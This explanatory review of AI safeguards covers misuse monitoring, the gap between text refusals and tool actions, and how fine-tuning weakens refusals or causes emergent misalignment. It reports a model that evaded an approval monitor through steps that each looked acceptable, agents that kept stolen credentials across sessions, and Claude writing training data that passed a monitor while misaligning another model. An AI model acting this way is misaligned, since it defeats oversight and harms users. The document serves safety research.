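
Anthropic's compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 and opened as a public beta in November. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Flags go to the customer's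 staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that a flag arrives as a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers and which the customer's security team can feed into its usual monitoring software. As an example of the kind of operation the system is meant to catch, Pogorelec describes an attack on about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

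When harm is rare, many flags are likely to be false alarms, so it makes sense to send them to the customer, where people who know the business can quickly dismiss a false alarm about a colleague. This works less well if the customer is the attacker or if nobody there reads the alerts. The announcement gives no figures for how much misuse the system catches or how many false alarms it raises. Comparing records within one company also can't reveal a project that someone has split among several unrelated providers.

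### Actions that text checks do not cover

An agent can call tools as well as write answers. These tools are programs that send emails, change files or run commands, and a written refusal does little good if the tool call goes ahead. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found cases in all six models they tested where the model refused a harmful request in its text but carried out the forbidden action through a tool in the same response. Adding safety instructions still left 219 such cases, which a guard that read only the text would have recorded as successful refusals.

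Safety training may carry over badly from conversation to action. *Behavior Beyond Text*, an October 2026 study of refusals in agents, put 2,304 prompts to models both as chat and as tasks with tools. In the worst case, a model made the unsafe tool call for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models whose activations the researchers examined, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. This is a problem for probes as well as for safety tuning, because a probe trained on conversations might depend on that signal. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on tool calls and the results those calls returned, which is probably the right response.

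Checking each tool call separately isn't enough. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model that learned an approval system's weaknesses and got around it by taking steps that each looked acceptable. The company paused its internal use of the model and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It now runs activation classifiers alongside automated investigators that follow a model's reasoning and tool use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

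*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) notes that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through the point where its operator has placed it. A gateway between an agent and its tools can inspect each request in detail, but the agent's code may also open a network connection directly, bypassing the gateway. Monitoring in the operating system detects nearly every action, but not the content that would show its purpose.

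## How further fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples contain nothing dangerous. Deliberate attacks are easier to understand because their examples directly contradict the safety tuning. A one-parameter model is enough to show why these examples have such a strong effect.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose one number, $z$, sets the chance that a model refuses a certain dangerous request:

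$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Safety tuning has raised $z$ to about 3.89, so the model refuses 98% of the time. The loss is again the negative log probability of the example answer. With a step size of 1, each training example changes $z$ as follows:

$$z \to z + (1-p) \ \text{ for a refusal}, \qquad z \to z - p \ \text{ for compliance}$$

One more refusal example adds 0.02 to $z$, and $p$ stays at about 0.980. One compliance example subtracts 0.98, which is 49 times as much, so $p$ falls to about 0.948 and the failure rate rises from 2% to 5.2%. Undoing that change would take about 31 refusal examples. If the model were instead trained on four more compliance examples, $p$ would fall below one half.

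Training corrects large errors more strongly than small ones. A model that already refuses 98% of the time learns almost nothing from another example of refusal, but an example of compliance changes it much more because the model gave that answer a probability of only 2%. A model that always replied in French would be just as sensitive to an example in English, so the effect is not specific to safety. It also helps with repairs, because once a model has stopped refusing, examples of refusal produce the large corrections.

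Real training takes much smaller steps and spreads them over billions of shared parameters, so an example about burglary may or may not affect refusals about poison. The toy model also omits the effect of harmless data. A summary of a court ruling neither refuses nor complies with a dangerous request, so it would not change $z$ here, but training a real model on it may still affect the model's refusals.

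According to *GradShield* (2026), Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that deliberate harmful fine-tuning was an effective way to weaken safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) credits other researchers with showing that it was cheap. Accidental loss of safeguards is harder to explain and probably affects many more people who fine-tune models.

### Losing safeguards by accident

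*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes several studies in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data partly removed a model's safeguards. In one of them, examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken the safeguards most.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted unsafe answers to harmful requests before and after training on Alpaca, the public set of ordinary instructions that Bianchi and colleagues also used. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) and *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help).

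| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 Alpaca examples | 6.2% | 2.4% | 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 Alpaca examples | 7.3% | 4.5% | 63.6% |
| Springer and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 100 Alpaca examples | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Springer and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 100 maths problems | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
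| Springer and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 100 Alpaca examples | 1.24 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| Springer and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 100 maths problems | 1.24 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 Alpaca examples | 1.01 | 1.13 | not tested |

The training method probably explains most of the disagreement about Llama-3.1-8B. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples made it answer three-quarters of the harmful requests unsafely, while LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights, did not make it less safe at that scale. But Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, became less safe even with LoRA.

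Full fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiments also reduced the model's general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A company that tested such a model for ordinary ability would probably reject it. LoRA with 5,000 examples is more worrying because the model still scored 65.3% on MMLU, and so would have seemed fine in ordinary use, but gave unsafe answers to 44.8% of the harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B's rate under the same treatment was only 9.1%, so one model's result is a poor guide to another's. *GradShield* adds that measured safety can depend heavily on small choices in how researchers run the test.

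### Curvature that bends training towards safety

Springer and colleagues try to explain why fine-tuning on harmless tasks, such as maths problems, can weaken a model's refusals. This is puzzling because safety seems to depend on a small part of the model. In earlier work they cite, changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while changing a random 3% made almost no difference. A model with a billion parameters can change in a billion independent directions. If only 1,000 of them matter for safety, a random update would on average have a millionth of its squared length in those directions. By this reasoning, learning to solve maths problems should leave refusals almost unchanged.

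Their answer is that training may begin by avoiding the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. For a small change in the parameters, $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the model's safe answers change in each direction. After training for a time $t$, the parameters have moved by about

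$$\Delta\theta \approx -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and $H$ is its curvature, which describes how the slope changes as the parameters move. Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may have one.

A made-up model with two parameters shows the effect. The parameter $a$ is skill at maths and $s$ is a setting that safety depends on. Both start at 0, and the fine-tuning loss is $-a - 0.1as$. At the start, changing $s$ doesn't affect the loss, so the first step moves only $a$. Once $a$ has grown, raising $s$ also lowers the loss, so $s$ rises to about $0.05t^2$ after training time $t$. If the damage to safety is $4s^2$, the damage is about 0.01 at $t=1$ and 0.16 at $t=2$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, because $s$ grows with the square of time and the damage grows with the square of $s$.

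Springer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, safety loss grows at least this fast early in training. That would explain why refusals can persist for a while and then seem to collapse. One condition is that the curvature points towards the sensitive directions. They did not check this in their experiments because the calculation takes too much compute for models of any useful size.

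The experiments did confirm that a few directions dominate $F$. They also measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved in those directions. With full fine-tuning, this overlap was high for training on bad medical and risky financial advice, which gave harmfulness scores of 3.65 to 3.86, and mostly lower for ordinary data. But the overlap failed to identify a dangerous selection of Alpaca examples, and it did not track harm under LoRA. Overlap at the end of training would also be high if the model had moved directly in the sensitive directions from the first step. The experiments therefore support the idea of sensitive directions much better than the idea of bending.

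The paper calls the degradation inevitable when its conditions hold, but its results include cases with no degradation. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before LoRA training and 1.10 after it, whether the training data was maths problems or summaries of conversations.

### A broken route from recognition to refusal

Guo and colleagues argue that a model learns to recognise harmful content during pretraining, and that safety tuning mostly trains it to turn that recognition into a refusal. They think fine-tuning on harmless data disrupts the link between recognition and refusal in the last layers but leaves the recognition intact.

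To test this, they converted the activations at each layer into scores for words, then compared the scores for refusal words and compliance words. In the safe model, refusal words scored higher by the last layers. In the fine-tuned model, refusal scores still rose from layer to layer, so the model had apparently kept some of what it needed to refuse, but compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher.

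They also copied the safe model's last-layer activations into the fine-tuned model at the start of its answer, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's lead for refusal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model computes its next-word probabilities directly from the last layer. The copy would therefore restore nearly all of the original behaviour whatever had gone wrong in earlier layers.

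Starting every answer with an apology is a more interesting test, because it changes no parameters. The apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in a Llama model that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the harmless fine-tuning, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in one that had received 256. But a refusal is the natural way to continue after "I'm sorry", whatever the request in almost all cases, so the result would be more convincing if the model still helped with harmless requests after the same opening.

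The two geometric accounts agree that safety depends on relatively few directions but disagree about how sharply curved those directions are. In Springer and colleagues' theory, safety is brittle because it sits in sharply curved directions from the start. Guo and colleagues found that safety tuning made the curvature about a hundred times smaller across most layers. It rose again only after the harmless fine-tuning, by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions. If the curvature rises only after the refusals are lost, it is unlikely to have caused the loss.

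Some of this flattening may be a by-product of the measurement. Guo and colleagues calculate curvature from the squared slope of the log probability of a refusal. In the one-parameter model this is $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.0004 when the model refuses 98% of the time and 0.25 when it refuses half the time. A model will therefore look flat when it refuses reliably and sharp once it has stopped refusing, whatever the cause. But the one-parameter model can't explain why the change was concentrated in the last layers, and this concentration remains the better evidence for a broken route.

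### The choice of harmless examples

An older explanation is that harmless data weakens safeguards because a minority of the examples produce training updates that oppose safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. One selection method reduced unsafe answers from 83.0% to 54.2% in the Llama model trained with 256 extra safety examples. In the model trained with 10,000, examples selected by another method led to more unsafe answers than random ones did (70.6% against 63.4%). The choice of examples matters, but with full fine-tuning, a small random set is enough to seriously weaken safeguards.

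Wang, Hu and colleagues examine how the model would have responded to each example before training. If it would have refused a harmless request and the example gives a helpful answer, training replaces a refusal with an answer. Harmful fine-tuning makes the same change on harmful requests. In the one-parameter model, the harmless example is therefore a contrary one.

Their best-controlled experiment used four datasets with the same 100 underlying tasks and the same harmless answers, but Llama-3.1-8B at first refused the requests in some datasets more often than in others.

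| Harmless requests refused before training | Harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

The original Alpaca versions of the tasks gave a score of 1.00. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the trend is steady, and the effect appeared in all three models tested in the main comparison. In that comparison, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.82 after training on harmless requests that it tended to refuse and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The model trained on harmless requests refused ordinary instructions about as often as before (3.5% against 3.0%), so its safety had changed without a general breakdown.

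How often a model initially refuses the requests in a fine-tuning dataset does not alone determine how much training on them weakens its safeguards. The model at first refused 91% of the requests in one dataset and 94% in another. After training on the first dataset, it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests, compared with only 5% after training on the second. In the second dataset, the model could learn a narrow rule that fitted the training requests, so it kept its general tendency to refuse.

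People who try to fix over-refusal make this kind of change on purpose. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to answer harmless political questions that it had been refusing, it also refused slightly fewer harmful ones, even though the training data included thousands of refusals. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on questions about overdoses might accidentally weaken the model's refusals too, with no refusals in its data to limit the effect.

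Most ordinary datasets should carry less of this risk. When Wang, Hu and colleagues mixed their examples with ordinary ones, most of the harm appeared only once the risky examples made up more than 70% of the data. Their explanation therefore fits specialised datasets better than it fits the collapse Guo and colleagues saw with random Alpaca examples, few of which a safe model would refuse. The researchers also don't yet have a general way to tell in advance whether a narrow rule is available for a given dataset, so a company still has to fine-tune the model and test it to find out how much safety it has lost.

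### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users want.

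The best-known figure, that 20% of answers were misaligned, comes from eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of wrong advice in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

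Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but for code it took three-quarters. Language models wrote the wrong advice in these experiments, but datasets written by people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. A health company whose dataset has as many unsafe answers as HealthCareMagic-100k should therefore probably worry more about careless medical answers than about broad misalignment.

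#### The persona explanation

The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many simpler features. One feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and training on wrong advice strengthened it. Strengthening this feature directly in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers rarer. Their explanation is that wrong advice makes the model more likely to behave like a type of person it learned about in pretraining.

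*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Fine-tuning also weakens features linked to the model's role as an assistant. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reactivating some of these features made misaligned models aligned again. As in Guo and colleagues' account of lost refusals, fine-tuning seems to shift the balance between tendencies the model already has. That would help explain how a few thousand examples about code can change so much of the model's other behaviour.

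#### Attempts to replicate it

Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs. Misalignment appeared late, after the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task.

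Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models. This may be partly because the test includes questions about harm and human safety, which overlap with the training material. On a separate test of truthfulness, seven of the 12 got worse. Size doesn't guarantee safety either. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The effect is real, but insecure code, which made it famous, is one of the less reliable ways to cause it.

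A single overall rate of bad behaviour can also fail to show which behaviours have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models and 13 datasets for eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. Rao and colleagues saw little change on a standard test of harmful requests, even though their model gave bad answers to innocent questions. A developer who tests only for refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

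### How easily the damage reverses

OpenAI's researchers took the GPT-4o they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The company's plain-language account, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), rounds this to 0%. Training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the insecure code, worked nearly as well and reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%.

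After 180 steps of repair training, some kinds of misbehaviour had still not returned to their original level on a wider set of tests. The model repaired with health advice had apparently lost its broad misalignment, but it still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

Lost refusals can return just as quickly. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. The one-parameter model predicts this fast recovery, because refusals are contrary examples for a model that has stopped refusing. But a model that refuses everything would also give no unsafe answers. Guo and colleagues tested the repaired models' knowledge and reasoning, but those tests would not reveal over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues'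 experience with training on refusals alone suggests that over-refusal could be severe.

It is also unclear how long a repair lasts. Rao and colleagues trained their model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice restored good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice did not undo it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round did misalign the model. They also conclude that the rapid recovery largely disappeared, though their results show this less clearly. The results come mainly from one model and one dataset. A company that has repaired a model this way should assume that the next round of fine-tuning could damage it again.

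### Guard classifiers

Operators also have good reasons to fine-tune guard classifiers, such as helping a bank's guard understand financial jargon. Since most guards are language models, training on harmless data might damage them in the same way. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guards on 2,000 Alpaca examples and measured how often each refused 20 harmful prompts.

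| Guard | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (2 billion parameters) | 85% | 0% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 35% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 5% | 15% |

The researchers conclude that guards are more fragile than general models because they concentrate their knowledge of harm in a few internal directions. The evidence is thin. Each of the 20 prompts counts for five percentage points, so the change in Llama Guard amounts to two prompts. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for keywords, but a guard is meant to return a label such as "unsafe", not a refusal. This may be why the untouched Llama Guard appeared to refuse only one prompt in 20. These numbers don't measure how much harmful text any of the guards would have missed.

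Granite Guardian's collapse looks real. All its outputs became unclassifiable, and the measured distance between its activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell to exactly zero, which suggests that training had broken the model outright, perhaps through a numerical fault. An operator would notice unclassifiable outputs on the first day, so a guard that still returned valid labels but missed more of the harmful text would be more dangerous.

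WildGuard may have come closer to that. On four larger sets of harmful prompts, the share of its responses that another guard classified as harmful rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. But this test again treats WildGuard as a chatbot and does not measure its accuracy as a classifier.

The training data were also unlike what a bank would use. Alpaca trains a model to carry out instructions, which is almost the opposite of a guard's task. A bank would train on financial requests labelled as allowed or not, as Choi and colleagues did for ExpGuard. A fair test would be to fine-tune a guard on harmless, correctly labelled text from one field, then count its false negatives and false positives in all the others.

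## How to keep safeguards when a model is fine-tuned again

A company that fine-tunes a model can screen the data beforehand, alter the training so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests, and test and repair the finished model. These measures are fairly cheap, and in published tests they prevent much of the accidental damage to safeguards. They are far less effective against someone who wants to remove the safeguards, and a person who has downloaded the weights can skip them all.

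### Screening the training data

Running a guard classifier over the training examples takes little effort and catches openly harmful answers, but it misses examples that weaken refusals even though their content is harmless. Wang, Hu and colleagues weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals with such examples, and Llama Guard flagged none of them.

A more ambitious kind of screening estimates what each example would do to the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, first train two reference copies, one on 3,000 harmful examples and the other on pairs of answers in which people preferred the safer one. The change in weights from the original model to each copy gives them a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. Their software then calculates how a single training step on each example would change the weights, and gives the example $z$ a risk score:

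$$r(z) = \sum_m \big(\hat u_m(z)\cdot \hat d_m - \hat u_m(z)\cdot \hat s_m\big)$$

Here $\hat u_m(z)$ is the change to weight matrix $m$, and $\hat d_m$ and $\hat s_m$ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix, all scaled to length 1. Suppose a model had one matrix with only two numbers, and the danger direction was (1, 0) and the safety direction was (0, 1). An example that moved the weights along (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and one that moved them along (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Without the scaling, examples with short answers tended to get high scores whether or not they did more damage.

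To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in Dolly, a public set of ordinary instructions, and took 1,000 from each of five levels of risk. They trained a separate model on each group and measured how many harmful requests it answered unsafely.

| Risk level of the training examples | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 71.27% | 79.82% | 45.27% |
| Second | 29.45% | 57.27% | 14.73% |
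| Middle | 10.18% | 37.45% | 5.45% |
| Fourth | 7.27% | 5.27% | 2.55% |
| Lowest | 2.55% | 4.73% | 0.36% |

A simpler tool, a ready-made model that rates the safety of text, separated the highest and lowest groups nearly as well as the new score. The gap between those groups averaged 43.8 percentage points across all the tests for the text rater and 49.9 for the new score. The new score was much better at ranking the groups in between. It put all five groups in the right order in 10 of 12 tests, while the text rater did so in one of six. A company that only wants to drop its worst examples might reasonably start with the text rater.

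The new score requires a gradient calculation for every example and the reference copies, one of which is deliberately harmful. A small model can score examples for a larger one, since Qwen3-8B's scores also ranked the groups correctly for the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Scores carry over less well between model families. When Qwen3-8B chose the examples for Llama-3.1-8B, Llama answered 28% of harmful requests even after fine-tuning on the lowest-risk group.

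Removing risky examples can also help over several rounds of training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) filters out examples that produce unusually large training updates. This cut the rate of successful attacks on a Llama 3.1 model from 44.2% to 18.3%. But a hospital's riskiest examples may be questions about overdoses, and dropping them would remove part of what it wanted the model to learn.

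Screening is less reliable when someone writes the data to get past it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model but pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded, given enough attempts. The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided by letting Claude practise against the monitor, whereas a fine-tuning service can limit how often a customer tries and treat repeated rejections as a warning. The experiment therefore proves that such data exist but gives little evidence of how often an outsider would get them through.

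The effect of a file can also depend on the rest of the training data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a harmless habit, answering in German. They had a model instructed to use only German write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on them alone. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 clean ones written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never in tests with other names or no name.

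Their explanation is that in the first set the name and the task always occur together, and training links the habit mainly to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the habit, so training on both links the habit to the name. In another experiment, adding clean data raised misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under one set of standing instructions, while the rate under ordinary instructions didn't change. A trial run on a suspicious file alone can therefore miss a problem that appears when the file is mixed with other data. The company has to test the model trained on the complete mixture, and some of the test prompts should resemble the training data.

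### Adding safety to the training loss

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model no reason to keep refusing. A company can supply one by adding two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta L_{\text{safety}} + \lambda D$$

$L_{\text{safety}}$ is the loss on safety examples mixed into the company's data, and $D$ measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ control how much each term counts, and a weight of zero removes its term.

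Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested the two terms separately and together in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. They added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these 500, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with an answer. They calculated $D$ on the 500 safety examples as the squared difference between the two models' raw scores for each possible token. The table shows results averaged over three task orders.

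| Model and training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| With safety examples | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| With output matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| With both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
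| Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| With safety examples | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| With output matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| With both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Safety examples almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harder harmless requests. When the loss included both terms, switching to equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples lowered Mistral's refusals of these requests by 11 to 15 percentage points in the two task orders tested, but raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points. Task scores hardly differed between methods, so a company that measured only those would not notice that its model had started refusing customers' harmless requests.

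Output matching preserved the original model's behaviour, both good and bad. That works well for Llama, which already rarely answered harmful requests, although it also means that Llama still refuses most of the harder harmless ones. It does little for Mistral, which already answered half of the harmful requests. A company should therefore test the original model before deciding to preserve its behaviour.

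The order of the tasks also made a large difference when the researchers trained Llama on the tasks alone. The model ended up answering between 19.6% and 52.1% of harmful requests, and the rates were highest when the science questions came last. When the same questions came first, the rate after that round was only 10.4%, so a safety test after the first round is a poor guide to the model's safety after the third.

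*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared output matching with several other ways to stop a model from forgetting, using three models and three tasks. Output matching gave the best balance of safety and usefulness, and it remained effective even when a large share of the training data was harmful.

Mixing the original developer's safety examples into the new training data would be simplest, but *GR-SAP* (2026) notes that these examples are often unavailable even for open models and proposes generating substitutes.

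### How tightly to hold the model

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one token, it is

$$D = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{P_0(v)}$$

where $P(v)$ and $P_0(v)$ are the probabilities that the new and original models assign to each possible token $v$. Suppose the only choice is between refusing and complying, and the original model refuses 98% of the time. If the new model refuses 90% of the time, $D$ is about 0.08. If it refuses half the time, $D$ is about 1.27, or 15 times as much, so the penalty tolerates small changes and strongly discourages large ones.

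The penalty doesn't distinguish between losing a refusal and learning a new skill. Suppose a task calls for a token to which the original model gave a probability of 0.001. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the combined loss is lowest when the new probability is about 0.97. With $\lambda$ at 1, it is lowest at about 0.18, so the model will mostly get that token wrong however long it trains. Even at 0.97, an answer that needed 50 such tokens would be right only about one time in five.

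Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues measured this tradeoff on Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They trained the model on subtly bad medical answers, calculating the penalty on the same examples, and then counted its misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They also counted its bad answers to medical questions to measure whether it could still learn from the training data.

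| $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Bad answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% |

Setting the penalty to 0.1 removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment and preserved most of the learning, but at 0.3 the model learned very little.

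Kaczér and colleagues also tried harmless tasks with $\lambda$ at 0.1. One was arithmetic with the operators swapped, so that a plus sign might mean "multiply". On three versions of this task, the model got between 30% and 38% correct after ordinary fine-tuning, but never more than 1% with the penalty. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty may therefore be a problem mainly for tasks that contradict what the model has already learned, which are uncommon in ordinary business use.

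The penalty's effect also depends on which examples it covers. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a divergence penalty left the attack rate on Llama 3.1 almost unchanged, at 43.6% against 44.2%. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's version, which acted directly on harmful requests, kept Llama 3 close to its original safety. A penalty calculated only on summaries of court rulings keeps those summaries close to the original model's, but it doesn't directly limit changes in how the model answers questions about poison.

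Kaczér and colleagues preferred mixing harmless examples into the training data. They chose ordinary questions and answers on which deliberately misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model, since training on these should counteract misalignment most. Many of the highest-ranked examples were refusals, and training on those made the model's answers incoherent, so the researchers removed them. Enlarging the training set by 5% with the remaining examples cut misaligned answers by an average of 94.3% across four kinds of bad training data, without blocking the harmless tasks. The method was weaker on a 32-billion-parameter model, where 7.89% of answers were still misaligned after training on bad medical data, compared with 2.50% with the divergence penalty. Nearly all of these scores come from single training runs.

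Another of their methods adds a signal for "evil" to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the signal is already present, training does less to build the trait into the weights. This reduced misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model by 96.6%, but it failed badly with reinforcement learning. A smaller model that should have improved from 66% to 91% on maths problems fell to 38% when the signal was strong.

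Other methods restrict how fine-tuning can change the weights. SaLoRA keeps LoRA's updates away from directions that matter for safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model refused 82% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmless data, it refused 95% with ordinary LoRA and 99% with SaLoRA. When 5% of the training data was openly harmful, attacks succeeded 84% to 88% of the time with SaLoRA, compared with 94% to 96% with ordinary LoRA.

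Guo and colleagues tried a method that steers training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights have less effect. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of harmful requests unsafely with this method and 63.6% without it. The protection had gone after 5,000 examples, when the rates were 60.3% with the method and 57.9% without it.

### Testing and repair after training

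After fine-tuning a model, a company needs to repeat the safety tests it ran on the original, with the same requests and scoring, whatever it did before and during training. The tests should also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which can reveal over-refusal, and ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, which can reveal emergent misalignment.

Good results from the original model cannot replace these tests. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every question and still react differently to the same training. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. The two versions therefore give the same output for every input. But a small training step changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the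 first version and about 100 for the second, so the same step changes the second version's product about 50 times as much.

The researchers also trained a model to be so fragile that a single harmless update made it misaligned. They don't claim that this happens in ordinary development. The result is most worrying for a company that takes a model from a source it doesn't trust.

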